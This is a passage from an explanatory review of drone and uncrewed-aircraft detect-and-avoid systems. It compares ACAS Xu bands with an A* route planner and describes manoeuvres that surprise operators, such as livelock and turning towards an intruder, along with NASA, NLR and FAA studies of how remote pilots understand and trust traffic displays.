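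This kind of planner is hard to use on small drones because some of the aircraft they meet, such as an ultralight without a transponder, do not share their routes. A drone that first detects the ultralight several hundred metres away has less than 20 seconds to avoid it, while the planner looks for conflicts over three minutes. The planner might keep drones apart from one another, or from crewed aircraft whose pilots share their plans. Drones would still need something like Amazon's manoeuvre or the short commands of ACAS sXu for late encounters with other aircraft.

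## Manoeuvres that operators do not expect

Avoidance manoeuvres that look wrong are sometimes errors and sometimes what the software's designers intended. An aircraft that turns towards another may be taking the shortest safe route around it or following a bad position estimate, and the operator cannot tell which from a map.

The table sorts these manoeuvres by cause. "Sound" means the manoeuvre is a reasonable way to keep the aircraft apart, given the information the software has.

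| Manoeuvre | Technical cause | What the operator sees | Sound or defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn towards the intruder | Passing behind is often the shorter way round | The two symbols converge faster | Sound |
| Turn wider than the bands require | The ownship waits for a faster intruder to cross | A long detour past usable headings | Sound |
| Repeated turning, or livelock | Guidance covers avoidance but not the return to course | Left and right turns with little progress | Each turn may be sound, but the sequence is a defect |
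| Reversed or strengthened command | The intruder departs from its predicted path | A descent becomes a climb, or a climb steepens | Usually sound |
| Turn and climb together | Separate horizontal and vertical logic | Two changes at once, or a second one partway through | Sound |
| Both aircraft climb, or both descend | Aircraft do not coordinate their early guidance | A height difference that fails to grow | Defect |
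| Different behaviour near an airport | The logic changes with airspace or altitude | Different responses to similar traffic | Intended |
| Manoeuvre with no visible traffic | Missing display data or a false track | A turn away from nothing | Sound if the traffic is real |
| Late, abrupt manoeuvre | Short detection range or a slow response | A long wait, then a sharp change | Sound as a last resort |

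### Turning towards the intruder

Suppose the ownship is flying north and the intruder west, both at 100 knots and on course to collide in 90 seconds. The intruder is 2.5 nautical miles ahead of the ownship and 2.5 to its right. A 30-degree turn in either direction makes the ownship miss the intruder by about 5,600 ft (ignoring the time the turn takes), which is more than the 4,000 ft well-clear distance for large uncrewed aircraft.

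If the ownship turns right, towards the intruder, the two aircraft are closest after 71 seconds, and the ownship can return to its route behind the intruder. If it turns left, they are closest after 123 seconds, because the ownship is flying partly in the same direction as the intruder. By then the ownship is 1.7 nautical miles left of its route, and the intruder is between it and the route.

Wang, Wu and Monk, in *Detect-and-Avoid Maneuver Planning* (2021), a NASA study, computed which turn costs less in 126 simulated encounters. The ownship flew at 80 or 100 knots, typical of mid-sized uncrewed aircraft, and had to stay well clear and rejoin its route at a fixed waypoint. For each encounter, an optimiser found the best path that began with a turn towards the intruder and the best that began with a turn away, and kept the cheaper one. The researchers ran it with two measures of cost. One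 was flight time. The other was deviation,

C = ∫ ψ² dt

where ψ is the angle between the aircraft's heading and its original course. Squaring the angle makes one large turn cost more than a small turn held for longer.

The optimiser's path turned towards the intruder in 65% of encounters when it minimised time and 66% when it minimised deviation. A simulated pilot using DAIDALUS, NASA's reference software for avoidance bands, always took the smallest turn that cleared the conflict. This pilot turned towards the intruder in only 47% of encounters. In 19% of encounters, the smallest turn was in the opposite direction to the optimiser's, which increased the time by 9% and the deviation by 61% on average.

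Turning away tends to be better when the ownship would already pass more than 1,000 ft in front of the intruder. In 24 encounters with a faster intruder on a course 45 degrees from the ownship's, the lowest-deviation path turned away by more than the bands required. The intruder crossed first, and the ownship then passed behind it. An operator would see the aircraft turn past several usable headings for no obvious reason.

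Human pilots usually turned towards the intruder too. They did so in 76% of the 231 encounters that Wang and colleagues examined from three earlier NASA human-in-the-loop simulations with active-duty pilots of uncrewed aircraft. The figure was 78% in a study of ACAS Xu and 69% in a test of display requirements, both on a simulated MQ-9 Reaper, and 79% in a study on the smaller RQ-7 Shadow. When the researchers reran the encounters as exact collision courses with the same speeds and angles, the optimiser turned towards the intruder every time.

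This turn should not be unfamiliar to a trained pilot, though about a quarter of the pilots' turns were in the opposite direction. Sensor errors and intruders that were not quite on a collision course may explain some of those turns. The sample also included only conflicts that pilots had resolved by turning. These pilots chose the turn themselves, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how they would react if the aircraft made it for them.

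### Back-and-forth turning

Livelock is harder to justify. For their 2026 study, Stroeve and colleagues simulated two encounters and showed videos of them to remote pilots. In both, the intruder flies north and the ownship approaches from its left, on a course of 90 degrees (east) in one and 45 degrees (north-east) in the other. Both aircraft fly at 120 knots and 8,000 ft and would collide if neither turned. The ownship has ACAS Xu and has to give way.

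A simulated operator follows the avoidance bands. It responds within a second, turns at 2 degrees per second towards the nearest edge of the bands, and turns back towards the original course whenever the bands allow. In the paper's example of the first step, the ownship is on course 90 and the bands cover 75 to 120. The nearest clear heading is 15 degrees to the left, compared with 30 degrees to the right, so the operator turns left to 75, which takes 7.5 seconds.

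Once the ownship points away from the conflict, the bands recede. When they no longer block the way back, the operator turns right again, which recreates the conflict. The bands return, and the operator turns left. The rule does not depend on whether the ownship is getting past the intruder.

In the 90-degree encounter, the ownship makes its first left turn about 100 seconds before the predicted collision. The bands then recede, and the ownship turns back. Over the next 35 seconds it turns away three more times and back twice. It eventually crosses one nautical mile in front of the intruder.

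The 45-degree encounter starts the same way, but the ownship never passes the intruder. It turns left and right until it is flying roughly parallel to the intruder, and the bands are still active when the simulation ends. The aircraft remain well clear in both encounters, so a safety count based only on separation would count both as successes.

The difference between the two outcomes comes largely from the angle. Two aircraft flying at the same speed v, on courses that differ by an angle θ, move relative to each other at

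w = 2v sin(θ/2)

At 120 knots this gives a relative speed of 170 knots for the 90-degree encounter, and 146 knots after a 15-degree left turn. In the 45-degree encounter, the same turn cuts the relative speed from 92 knots to 62. Each left turn reduces the relative motion the ownship needs to get past, until the courses are parallel and there is none. A 30-degree right turn would have raised the relative speed from 92 knots to 146. Some of the remote pilots who watched the videos wanted the ownship to turn right from the start.

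The A* route planner guided the ownship to the right in both encounters, taking it 1.3 nautical miles behind the intruder each time. It gave this guidance 160 seconds before the predicted collision in the first encounter and 169 seconds before it in the second.

### What makes livelock better or worse

In the larger simulation by Stroeve and Kroon, aircraft using ACAS Xu lost well clear in 25% of runs and flew nine times as much extra distance as those using A*. The simulation also shows what makes the problem worse. The table gives the runs with sensor errors and a fixed response delay. Extra distance is the total for both aircraft.

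| Aircraft with the system | Response delay | ACAS Xu: lost well clear | ACAS Xu: extra distance | A*: lost well clear | A*: extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 s | 27% | 5.0 km | 0% | 0.9 km |
| One | 4 s | 29% | 5.3 km | 0% | 0.9 km |
| One | 12 s | 51% | 6.2 km | 0% | 1.0 km |
| Both | 1 s | 14% | 12.9 km | 0% | 1.0 km |
| Both | 4 s | 15% | 12.2 km | 0% | 1.0 km |
| Both | 12 s | 38% | 10.2 km | 0% | 1.0 km |

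A 12-second delay, which might include a call to air traffic control, roughly doubled the losses of well clear when one aircraft had ACAS Xu and nearly tripled them when both did. Equipping the second aircraft reduced the losses but made the flight paths much longer, because each aircraft kept turning in response to the other.

Small errors could also change the direction of the manoeuvre. In one error-free run of a 45-degree encounter with a 12-second delay, livelock added 15.5 km to the ownship's flight. In another run at the same angle and speed, but with sensor errors and a random delay, the ownship turned right and passed behind the intruder. It flew only 3.6 km extra, but it lost well clear. An operator who has watched one such encounter can't rely on the next one going the same way.

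Adding a third aircraft caused problems even when the aircraft stayed separated. In one example with ACAS Xu, all three aircraft stayed well clear of each other but two never reached their destinations, whereas all three arrived with A*.

A faster response does not always help. In *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024) simulated one encounter between an aircraft climbing at 800 ft per minute and another descending at the same rate on a course 45 degrees away. Both had ACAS Xu, and both simulated operators followed its bands exactly. With delays of mostly 14.5 seconds, the aircraft passed each other after flying an extra 16,800 ft horizontally. With delays of mostly 4.5 seconds, they fell into livelock and flew an extra 53,400 ft before the simulation ended. The horizontal bands changed every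 3.6 seconds on average for each aircraft. When the researchers added sensor errors to the short-delay case, the livelock broke in seven runs out of ten.

These results depend heavily on the simulated operator. NASA's human-in-the-loop trials of an early ACAS Xu found no livelock, and a person can notice when repeated turns make no progress. But at least one pilot in those trials lost well clear by returning to the route too soon, the mistake that the simulated operator repeats in a livelock. Stroeve and Kroon still call livelock "a clear weakness" of ACAS Xu's early guidance, which seems fair because the software leaves the operator to work out how to return to the route.

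According to the 2024 paper, an automatic response that strictly followed the bands could end up in livelock. This is a good reason not to connect the bands directly to an autopilot, and it also explains the interest in systems that know the planned route. *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (Bahari Kordabad, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposes one based on model predictive control, which plans a stretch of flight ahead and keeps replanning as the situation changes.

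### Commands that reverse or combine

A resolution advisory (RA) can change while the aircraft is still carrying it out. If the intruder turns or levels off, a climb that looked best five seconds earlier may now lead towards the intruder. ACAS Xu may strengthen the command or reverse it.

A reversal looks worse than it is because an aircraft takes time to change direction. The expected response time in the ACAS Xu standards is up to 5 seconds for a first command and up to 2.5 seconds for a later one. If the ownship is descending at 1,000 ft per minute when the command changes to a climb, and it takes the full 2.5 seconds to respond, it then needs another 1.6 seconds to stop descending at an acceleration of 0.33 g, which is about the sharpest response assumed in the standards. For about four seconds, the display shows a climb command while the aircraft descends some 55 ft, and an operator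 could easily conclude that the aircraft is not responding.

Pilots can also become less likely to follow commands that change several times in a row. In NASA's trials, they followed 94% of first horizontal commands but fewer than half of those from the fourth update onwards.

Simulations support turning and climbing at once, even though it can look like an overreaction. In the 2024 simulations by Stroeve and colleagues, operators who followed the early guidance in both dimensions lost well clear in 2.8% of encounters, compared with 12.5% for those who followed only the vertical guidance and 16.7% for those who followed only the horizontal guidance. These figures come from 72 encounters without sensor errors, so small differences between them mean little. Following both also worked better in simulations with sensor errors. An operator who accepts the climb but cancels the turn because it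 seems unnecessary loses much of the protection.

The vertical part does sometimes go wrong. Aircraft with compatible systems coordinate their RAs but not their remain-well-clear guidance. In the encounter between a climbing and a descending aircraft, this lack of coordination led both to move in the same vertical direction, which cancelled some of the benefit. Each was following guidance that was sensible on its own, so neither operator would have seen anything wrong with their own aircraft's guidance.

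### Different behaviour near airports

ACAS Xu can respond differently to similar traffic at different altitudes, because it suppresses descend commands near the ground and adjusts the sensitivity of its logic with height. An operator who has learned in cruise that the aircraft tends to descend below traffic may be surprised when it does something else at low altitude.

Flight tests have shown a change of this kind around an airport. In April 2026, Reliable Robotics, a Californian company developing autonomous flight for the Cessna Caravan, announced that it had completed a series of tests for the FAA. They included planned encounters with other aircraft in and around the traffic pattern at Hollister Municipal Airport, and simulations with the real hardware. The company found that the behaviour and output of ACAS X changed between en-route airspace and the terminal area around the airport.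 AIN's *Reliable Completes Detect and Avoid Tests Near Airports* (2026) also reports the change.

Reliable Robotics says this is intended and argues that pilots flying under instrument rules make a similar adjustment when they join aircraft flying visually. The reasoning is plausible, since aircraft in a traffic pattern routinely fly closer together than they do en route, and unchanged settings could produce many nuisance alerts. But the account comes from the system's developer and doesn't say how remote pilots reacted to the change. The test aircraft, a single-engine Caravan that normally carries passengers or freight, was also not small.

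Operators are likely to have trouble when an aircraft crosses from one kind of airspace to the other. If the display does not indicate that the logic has changed, they could take a missing alert near an airport as a sign of a failed sensor.

### Traffic that the operator cannot see

An operator may see the aircraft turn away from an empty part of the map, possibly because real traffic is missing from the display. ACAS Xu runs on the aircraft and sends its guidance to the ground over the same radio link that carries other data. If the link slows down or fails, an automatic manoeuvre can begin before the operator has any sign of its cause. Wang and colleagues argue that an aircraft that has lost its link should be able to choose and fly a manoeuvre without help. This is sensible, but the operator then learns about the manoeuvre only afterwards or not at all.

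Other designs send traffic data up to the aircraft. Reliable Robotics' *UAS BAA Call 005 Final Report* describes a ground surveillance system that detects traffic and transmits the tracks to a detect-and-avoid processor on board. The aircraft can then respond to an intruder that its own sensors have not detected. If the ground station showed only the aircraft's own sensor data, the operator would not see that intruder, and a sound manoeuvre would look inexplicable.

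The avoidance software may also show real traffic in the wrong place. In Stroeve and Kroon's simulations, the bearing error had a standard deviation of 12 degrees. At three nautical miles, an error of that size moves the intruder's estimated position sideways by about 0.6 nautical miles. If the operator's map uses a more accurate source than the avoidance software, the ownship could appear to turn towards traffic it is meant to avoid.

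Finally, the software may manoeuvre to avoid an aircraft that is not there, for example because it has mistaken the top of a mast for one, as Amazon's engineers anticipated. A manoeuvre for such a false track is a defect in detection, even if the direction follows correctly from the data. It may be harmless on its own, but it could carry the aircraft towards something real. It is unclear how often false tracks cause manoeuvres in service, and this cannot be estimated from the simulations above because every intruder in them was real.

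### Manoeuvres that start late

Late manoeuvres look alarming because the aircraft seems to do nothing while the intruder approaches. Sometimes the aircraft manoeuvres late because its sensor has only just detected the intruder. Amazon's drone can reliably detect an aircraft that broadcasts nothing from about one kilometre away. At that distance, a drone flying at 20 m/s towards an oncoming helicopter at 50 m/s has at most 14 seconds before they meet, and the tracking software needs some of that time to work out where the helicopter is going.

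If a person has to fly the manoeuvre, the delay between the aircraft and the operator also takes up time. Standards for large uncrewed aircraft allow up to one second to send data down, half a second to display it and one second to send a command back up. At a closing speed of 300 knots, the aircraft come nearly 1,300 ft closer in those two and a half seconds, not counting the operator's reaction time.

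A late manoeuvre can still prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC). In the 2024 simulations, the researchers also had operators ignore the early guidance and respond only to RAs. In the runs without sensor errors, the aircraft lost well clear in at least 75% of encounters, but none had an NMAC. When there were sensor errors and the operators could only turn, at least one run ended in an NMAC. An operator who judges a late manoeuvre by how close the intruder came might therefore call it a failure even though it prevented an NMAC. It is more useful to ask why the manoeuvre started late. The cause may be a short-range sensor, which is a known limit of the aircraft, or a slow response to a timely alert, which can be fixed.

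### Evidence from small drones

There appears to be no published case of a small drone making an automatic avoidance manoeuvre that surprised its operator. Apart from Amazon's drone, the aircraft in the encounters described above are large or mid-sized, and most of the encounters were simulated. Amazon's published tests of its avoidance directions were also simulations and involved no operators.

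Military Aerospace's *Vigilant Aerospace tests FlightHorizon PILOT Detect-and-Avoid system* describes ongoing flight tests of software that uses ACAS X algorithms to generate avoidance commands for smaller multirotor and fixed-wing aircraft. The article mentions no unexpected manoeuvres, but it relies on the company's account and doesn't describe what operators predicted or understood. The software selects different avoidance algorithms for different types of aircraft, so an operator who moved from a multirotor to a fixed-wing drone might have to learn to expect different manoeuvres.

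The lack of reports is not reassuring, because encounters with crewed aircraft are rare and an odd manoeuvre that ends safely may never be reported outside the company. The results for large aircraft also don't carry over directly. ACAS sXu uses the same basic method as ACAS Xu, so back-and-forth turning is worth testing for, but the NLR simulations didn't use ACAS sXu's tables or its smaller separation distances. Amazon's drone can't turn back and forth during a single manoeuvre, because it chooses its direction only once.

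## What the display shows and what operators understand from it

An operator can judge a manoeuvre only from the information that reaches the ground station. A left turn that looks sensible on a display showing the whole path round the intruder may be confusing on one that shows only which headings to avoid. Designers mostly show how to resolve a conflict as bands to avoid, a single command or a complete route.

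### Bands, commands and routes

In the earlier case, the ownship is flying east and ACAS Xu marks headings 075 to 120 as unsafe. The band display in the 2026 study by Stroeve and colleagues shows the ownship at the centre of a compass over a moving map. A yellow arc covers the unsafe headings, and both aircraft symbols turn from white to yellow. Rings at 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6 nautical miles help the operator judge distance.

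The operator can see at once that the current course is unsafe, but choosing a new one is harder. Turning right to 120 or beyond would take the ownship behind the intruder, while the smaller turn, left to 075, might not clear the intruder. The display doesn't show this, so the operator has to picture both aircraft moving forward on each heading. The operator also has to decide when it is safe to return to the original course.

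A resolution advisory (RA) commands a specific maneuver, so the pilot no longer chooses the heading. *UAS Pilot Assessments of Display and Alerting* (Smith, Rorie and colleagues, 2020) describes how a NASA simulator presented RAs from ACAS Xu. The intruder's symbol and the bands turned red, a green wedge marked the direction to fly, and a voice called out "Turn left" or "Climb". The control station filled in the new heading or altitude, so the pilot only had to check it and click "Send". The pilot knew what to do, but not why, for how long or what would come next.

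The route display in the 2026 study shows the ownship's planned route in blue. When the A* planner detects a conflict, the display adds blue segments that lead round the intruder and on to the destination. A green block marks the track to fly, a grey line shows the intruder's route, and an orange line shows how far apart the two aircraft will be when they pass. The operator no longer has to imagine how the encounter ends, but the display is accurate only if the intruder follows the grey line.

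| Presentation | What the operator sees | What the operator still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Bands | Headings or vertical speeds to avoid now | Which clear option to take, which side of the intruder it leads to, how long to hold it and when to return |
| Command | One heading, altitude or vertical speed to adopt now | The reason for it, how long it will last and what follows |
| Route | The whole path round the intruder | Whether the intruder will keep to its expected route, and why the software chose this path |

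Stroeve and colleagues compared bands with routes. They class bands as decision support, because the operator picks from a range of options. They class routes as resolution support, a higher level of automation, because the software proposes one answer. The NASA pilots used bands for early guidance and commands for late guidance, so neither study tested bands, routes and commands on the same problem.

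### Nine remote pilots and eight videos

For the 2026 study, researchers from NLR and Uppsala University jointly recruited nine professional remote pilots with BVLOS experience, eight men and one woman, aged 31 to 63. The pilots lived in six countries and had flown fixed-wing and multirotor drones for between 30 and 2,000 hours, in civil and military work that included surveillance and power-line inspection. Most had also worked elsewhere in aviation.

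Each pilot joined a video call of 70 to 90 minutes and watched eight videos of a simulated operator following the systems' guidance. The four videos for each system covered the 90-degree and 45-degree encounters from the previous section, each shown once with the map turning with the aircraft (track-up) and once with north fixed at the top. The ACAS Xu software came from the 2020 European standard. Five pilots saw ACAS Xu first and four saw the A* planner first. The researchers did not tell the pilots where either system came from.

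The researchers split each video into three or four clips. After each clip, they asked whether the pilot agreed with the turns and whether it was clear how the system had arrived at its guidance. At the end of each video, they asked how clearly the system had communicated the guidance and how easy it was to see how the guidance would help the aircraft pass the intruder safely. The pilot also had to pick the tracks of the two aircraft from six drawings. After each set of four videos, the researchers asked about risk, competence and trust, and at the end of the session they asked about overall preference.

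The researchers converted the five-point answers to a scale from 0% (everyone strongly disagreed) to 100% (everyone strongly agreed). An agreement score of 42% therefore means that the average answer was slightly on the disagreeing side of neutral, not that 42% of the pilots agreed.

### Agreement with the turns

Pilots' average agreement with ACAS Xu's first left turn ranged from 58% to 75% across the four videos. Those who disagreed often wanted to turn right and pass behind the intruder. Agreement fell as low as 42% in the later clips, in which the simulated operator kept turning away and back. Some pilots strongly objected to the repeated turns, while others found them acceptable even when the aircraft ended up flying parallel to the intruder.

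The A* planner's lowest average score was 75%, in the first video. Scores rose in later videos, perhaps because the pilots had got used to the display, and almost everyone fully agreed with the later turns. A few pilots would have made the first turn larger, and one suggested flying a full circle to let the intruder pass.

The pilots also explained their answers, and the researchers sorted these remarks into categories:

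| Remark | ACAS Xu bands | A* route |
|---|---|---|
| Would make a different manoeuvre | 43 | 20 |
| Too much turning left and right | 13 | 0 |
| Unsafe, making no progress or deadlocked | 6 | 0 |
| Strange manoeuvre | 6 | 4 |
| Agrees with the manoeuvre | 4 | 8 |
| Problem with the display | 22 | 7 |
| Good display | 6 | 15 |
| Understands the system only partially | 13 | 6 |
| Hard to maintain a mental picture | 1 | 6 |

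These are counts of remarks, so one pilot may account for several. The ACAS Xu videos also had 14 clips and the A* videos 12, which gave pilots slightly more chances to complain about ACAS Xu, but that can't explain a difference of 13 to 0 in remarks about oscillation. The 20 remarks in favour of a different manoeuvre under A* show that pilots can understand a plan and still dislike it.

### Clear guidance, unclear purpose

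The pilots mostly found it clear how each system had arrived at its guidance. ACAS Xu scored significantly lower on this question only in the first of its four videos. The pilots also mostly thought both displays communicated the guidance clearly.

Their answers differed much more when the researchers asked how the guidance would help the aircraft pass the intruder safely. Most pilots found this clear with the A* route but generally not with the ACAS Xu bands, although opinions on the bands varied widely. The ratings were lowest for the two 45-degree videos, in which the aircraft never got past the intruder.

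These answers are consistent with each other. A yellow arc is easy to explain because it means there is traffic in that direction and the aircraft should not fly there. But this explanation covers only the next few seconds, not the next two minutes. Stroeve and colleagues attribute the problem to a design choice, since the bands show which headings to avoid at the moment and do not resolve the whole conflict. Clearer colours or more training would therefore have limited benefit, because the software has no complete plan for the display to show.

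The results for the track drawings support the same conclusion. With nine pilots and four videos per system, the pilots chose the correct drawing of the aircraft's track in 28 of 36 cases (78%) for ACAS Xu and 29 of 36 (81%) for A*. Guessing would have produced about six correct answers per system. For the ACAS Xu videos of the 45-degree encounter, they chose correctly 89% of the time, although these were the videos in which they had most trouble seeing how the guidance would help the aircraft get past the intruder.

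The 45-degree encounter always came after the 90-degree one, so practice may have raised its score. The researchers also did not test whether participants could predict the next turn, which is harder than recognising a track afterwards. An operator deciding whether to override a manoeuvre needs to make that prediction.

The route display had weaknesses too. Pilots liked seeing the predicted path and the passing distance, and they found the green heading block more comfortable than the yellow bands. But some complained about the number of lines, and five remarks were about the lack of time information. Stroeve and colleagues conclude that the routes helped pilots build a stable mental picture of the traffic. Their own counts fit this conclusion poorly, since six remarks about difficulty keeping a mental picture were about the route display and only one was about the bands.

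### Trust, risk and preference

Trust in ACAS Xu averaged a little above the middle of the scale. Some pilots did not feel safe with its recommendations, while others considered it reliable. Trust in the A* planner was high and varied less between pilots, who also rated it as more competent and less risky. Many pilots pointed out that some risk always remains and that an operator should be cautious with either system.

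Eight of the nine pilots preferred the routes, which left them less to decide than the bands did. The ninth had no preference and said the choice depended on the type of operation. One pilot suggested drawing the route on top of the bands, which would keep the alternatives visible. The pilots were fairly evenly split on whether the map should turn with the aircraft.

### How much the comparison can bear

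The researchers calculated that, with nine people, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the systems only if it was large, at least 0.85 standard deviations. The similar scores for track recognition therefore do not establish that the two displays are equally good at showing what the aircraft did.

The preference for routes is convincing for these videos. If the eight pilots who expressed a preference had chosen at random, the chance of all eight agreeing would have been 1 in 128. The lower agreement with ACAS Xu's turns is also well supported, with p-values (the probability of a difference at least this large if the systems were equal) of 0.004 or less in three of the four comparisons.

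The results for trust (p = 0.033) and risk (p = 0.049) are weaker, and the researchers describe both comparisons as underpowered. They report no correction for the number of tests they ran. A simple correction for the three scales of risk, competence and trust would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and only competence (p = 0.011) would remain significant.

The order of the videos also affected perceived risk. Pilots who saw ACAS Xu after A* rated ACAS Xu riskier than those who saw it first, while pilots who saw A* second rated A* less risky than those who started with it. The result is tentative because the groups had only four and five pilots, but it suggests that pilots rated the second system partly by comparison with the first. An operator who has never seen a route display might therefore be fairly content with bands.

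The two systems also differed in much more than their displays, which is a more serious problem. The A* planner had the intruder's route, began its guidance about a minute earlier, turned the aircraft the other way and got it past the intruder. The study can't separate the benefit of drawing a route from the benefit of having a good one. Showing pilots the A* solution twice, once as a complete route and once only as a heading to fly, would help separate the two.

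The pilots also could not fly the aircraft themselves. The simulated operator always turned to the nearest edge of the bands, and some pilots said they would have turned to the far edge. Their low ratings therefore partly reflect the simulated operator's choices. Stroeve and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of interaction may have hurt ACAS Xu more than A*, and that its guidance can be more effective at larger angles or when the two aircraft differ enough in speed.

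Stroeve and Kroon, two of the paper's four authors, had developed the A* planner, and both encounters suited it. The paper declares no conflict of interest, and the pilots were not told where the systems came from, which removed one possible source of bias. A study by an independent team using other encounters would still provide stronger evidence.

The participants were professional drone pilots, but the aircraft in the videos flew at 8,000 ft and 120 knots, with no vertical manoeuvres and several miles in which to turn. The study therefore does not measure how operators understand a small drone's manoeuvre near the ground.

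### Pilots who could fly the aircraft

In NASA's June 2019 simulation of ACAS Xu, pilots could control the aircraft, which they couldn't do in the NLR videos. *ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019)* (Monk, Keeler and colleagues, 2020) reports that the simulation used a development version of the software called Run 5. Sixteen active-duty pilots of uncrewed aircraft flew a simulated MQ-9 by mouse and keyboard. Each flew four flights of about 45 minutes, with six planned conflicts per flight, while also answering chat messages and dealing with aircraft faults.

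Smith and colleagues report that these pilots rated the alerts and guidance at 4.15 out of 5 for clarity, 4.10 for reasonableness and 4.54 for effectiveness. The NLR pilots were much less positive about ACAS Xu. The difference may be partly because the NASA pilots could choose their own headings. The NASA pilots also had no route display to compare the guidance with, and their clarity rating does not establish whether they could see how the guidance would take them past the intruder, which the NLR pilots had trouble seeing.

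NASA's main comparison concerned where the information appeared. In one arrangement, the traffic and guidance were on the same screen as the map and the aircraft's controls. In the other, they had a screen of their own. The content was the same, yet its position affected how well the pilots thought they understood it:

| Pilots' rating | Same screen | Separate screen |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic information was easy to understand (out of 5) | 4.87 | 4.20 |
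| Early alerts and guidance were easy to understand (out of 5) | 4.60 | 4.13 |
| Location of traffic information helped to maintain separation (out of 5) | 4.80 | 3.33 |
| Mental demand (out of 7, lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.40 |
| Frustration (out of 7, lower is better) | 1.79 | 2.43 |

All five differences were statistically significant, two of them narrowly. When asked to choose directly, 88% preferred the single screen, but five pilots considered a separate screen acceptable in some circumstances, such as when too much data would crowd a single one. The preference for one screen matters for an operator whose traffic display is a tablet beside the drone's control station, because matching the aircraft on one map to those on the other takes some attention.

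The pilots were less sure about the stability of the commands. They rated the early guidance at 4.25 out of 5 for stability and the RAs at 3.81, with more disagreement. NASA's engineers had anticipated the problem. In a July 2019 briefing, NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Integration in the National Airspace System (NAS) Project* explained that the target heading had originally changed about once a second, which made it hard to follow. The engineers therefore limited the display to showing a stronger turn at most once every five seconds. Reversals and new commands still appeared immediately.

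Even at that pace, pilots said some updates seemed redundant because the aircraft was already turning. This may partly explain why they followed later updates less often than first commands. Their reasoning is understandable but can be wrong. If the aircraft is turning left through 070 towards 050 when the target becomes 030, nothing looks different at first, but the aircraft will stop turning 20 degrees too soon unless the pilot sends the new value. A pilot who sees only a new number can't tell whether it is a minor refinement or a response to something the intruder has just done.

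The pilots showed little interest in a text box for RA information or in automatic execution of the commands. Most wanted to make the final decision so they could prevent an undesirable manoeuvre, although some would have accepted automatic execution if they approved it first.

### Displays that steer the choice

The form of the display can also influence which manoeuvre an operator thinks of. Williams, Caddigan and Zingale (2017), in *An Investigation of Minimum Information Requirements for an Unmanned Aircraft System*, tested four traffic displays for the FAA in early 2016. Half of their 32 pilots had flown uncrewed aircraft, and the other half were instrument-rated pilots of crewed aircraft. The pilots flew a simulated Predator B or the slower Insitu Integrator, with alerts and guidance from NASA's DAIDALUS software.

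The basic display showed each aircraft's position, heading, relative height and projected path. The other three displays added to this. One marked where both aircraft would be at the closest point of approach (CPA), another covered the area to avoid with a coloured shape called a "blob", and the last showed bands on the heading, altitude and speed scales.

In a later analysis of the same data, Williams, Caddigan and Zingale (2018), in *UAS Pilot Traffic Avoidance Maneuver Preferences, Response Times, and ATC Interaction Decisions*, classified the pilot's first manoeuvre in 1,008 encounters. About half were turns and nearly all the rest were climbs or descents, with speed changes in only 2%. The proportions depended on the display:

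| Display | First manoeuvre was a turn | Pilots' average ranking (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic traffic display | 40% | 3.08 |
| With positions at the CPA | 45% | 2.80 |
| With area to avoid | 57% | 2.00 |
| With bands | 54% | 2.08 |

With the basic display, the pilots mostly climbed or descended. Earlier research had suggested they would turn, because a flat map shows horizontal separation better than vertical. They probably did this because changing height took less thought. Most pilots climbed or descended 1,000 ft, whereas to turn, they had to work out a heading. Turning became easier once the display marked the headings or the area to avoid. The bands also marked altitudes, but pilots who had them still turned more often than those with the basic display.

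The rankings also help to explain why the A* route was popular. Pilots ranked the display that marked the positions at the CPA only slightly above the basic one. It showed them how the encounter would end if nothing changed, but not what to do about it. The A* display showed a path and the passing distance it was expected to produce.

The geometry of the encounter influenced the pilots' choice of manoeuvre more than the display did. When their aircraft was descending towards an oncoming intruder, they chose a vertical manoeuvre 116 times and a turn only 6 times. When a climbing intruder was overtaking from behind, they turned 106 times and manoeuvred vertically 19 times. There was some evidence that they favoured vertical manoeuvres when less than 60 seconds remained before the closest point of approach.

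Two earlier NASA studies found no effect of the display on this choice. In one, which used only Predator pilots, 85% to 92% of manoeuvres were turns whichever display the pilots had. Williams and colleagues suggest that training or the control station may have influenced pilots more than the display did. Predator pilots learn to avoid traffic mainly by changing heading, while Global Hawk pilots learn to change altitude. Some control stations also make one kind of command easier to enter than the other.

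Operators who watch an automatic manoeuvre probably have the same habits. If their display emphasises headings, they may be more prepared for a turn than for a climb, and could be puzzled when a drone like Amazon's goes straight up. This is an inference from pilots who chose their own manoeuvres, and it needs testing with operators who have to predict which manoeuvre the aircraft will make.

### Feeling sure and being right

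Most of the evidence on pilots' understanding is their own opinion of it, which can be too generous. After each set of encounters, Williams and colleagues asked the pilots how often they had lost well clear. Their estimates totaled 169, but the actual number was 269. The gap was widest with the basic display, where the pilots estimated 43 losses and there were 83. That display did not indicate when well clear had been lost, which is hard to judge by eye because the definition includes a time term.

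The same caution applies to the NLR pilots' statements that the guidance was clear. Nobody asked them to explain how the bands worked or to predict where the bands would move next, so some pilots may have understood less than they thought.

Some pilots in the FAA simulations also confused the alert symbols. DAIDALUS uses yellow symbols for both its preventive alert, which requires the pilot only to monitor the traffic, and its corrective alert, which requires a manoeuvre. *Minimum Information Requirements for an Unmanned Aircraft System Detect-and-Avoid Traffic Display* (Williams, 2019) describes a follow-up simulation of a firefighting flight, after which 23 pilots were asked to identify the symbols. Only 57% recognised the corrective symbol, compared with 91% for the red warning symbol, and 39% thought both yellow symbols meant the same thing. These pilots had trained on crewed aircraft,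 and none had flown large uncrewed ones. In flight, a spoken alert would normally distinguish the two, but an operator who missed it would have to rely on the symbol.

In the 2017 study, 18 of 30 pilots believed, contrary to their instructions, that a preventive alert meant they would lose well clear unless someone changed course. But every encounter in that simulation required a manoeuvre, so the pilots had good reason to trust their experience over the briefing. Operators in service may learn in the same way. If an automatic turn nearly always follows a symbol on their display, they may come to read the symbol as announcing a turn, even if the manual defines it differently.

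## How quickly and how well operators respond to guidance

An operator who reads the display correctly still has to act before the intruder arrives. Shively and Fern (2016) told an FAA advisory subcommittee that NASA's display studies were meant to determine how much of the time available for avoidance pilots use.

### The stages of a response

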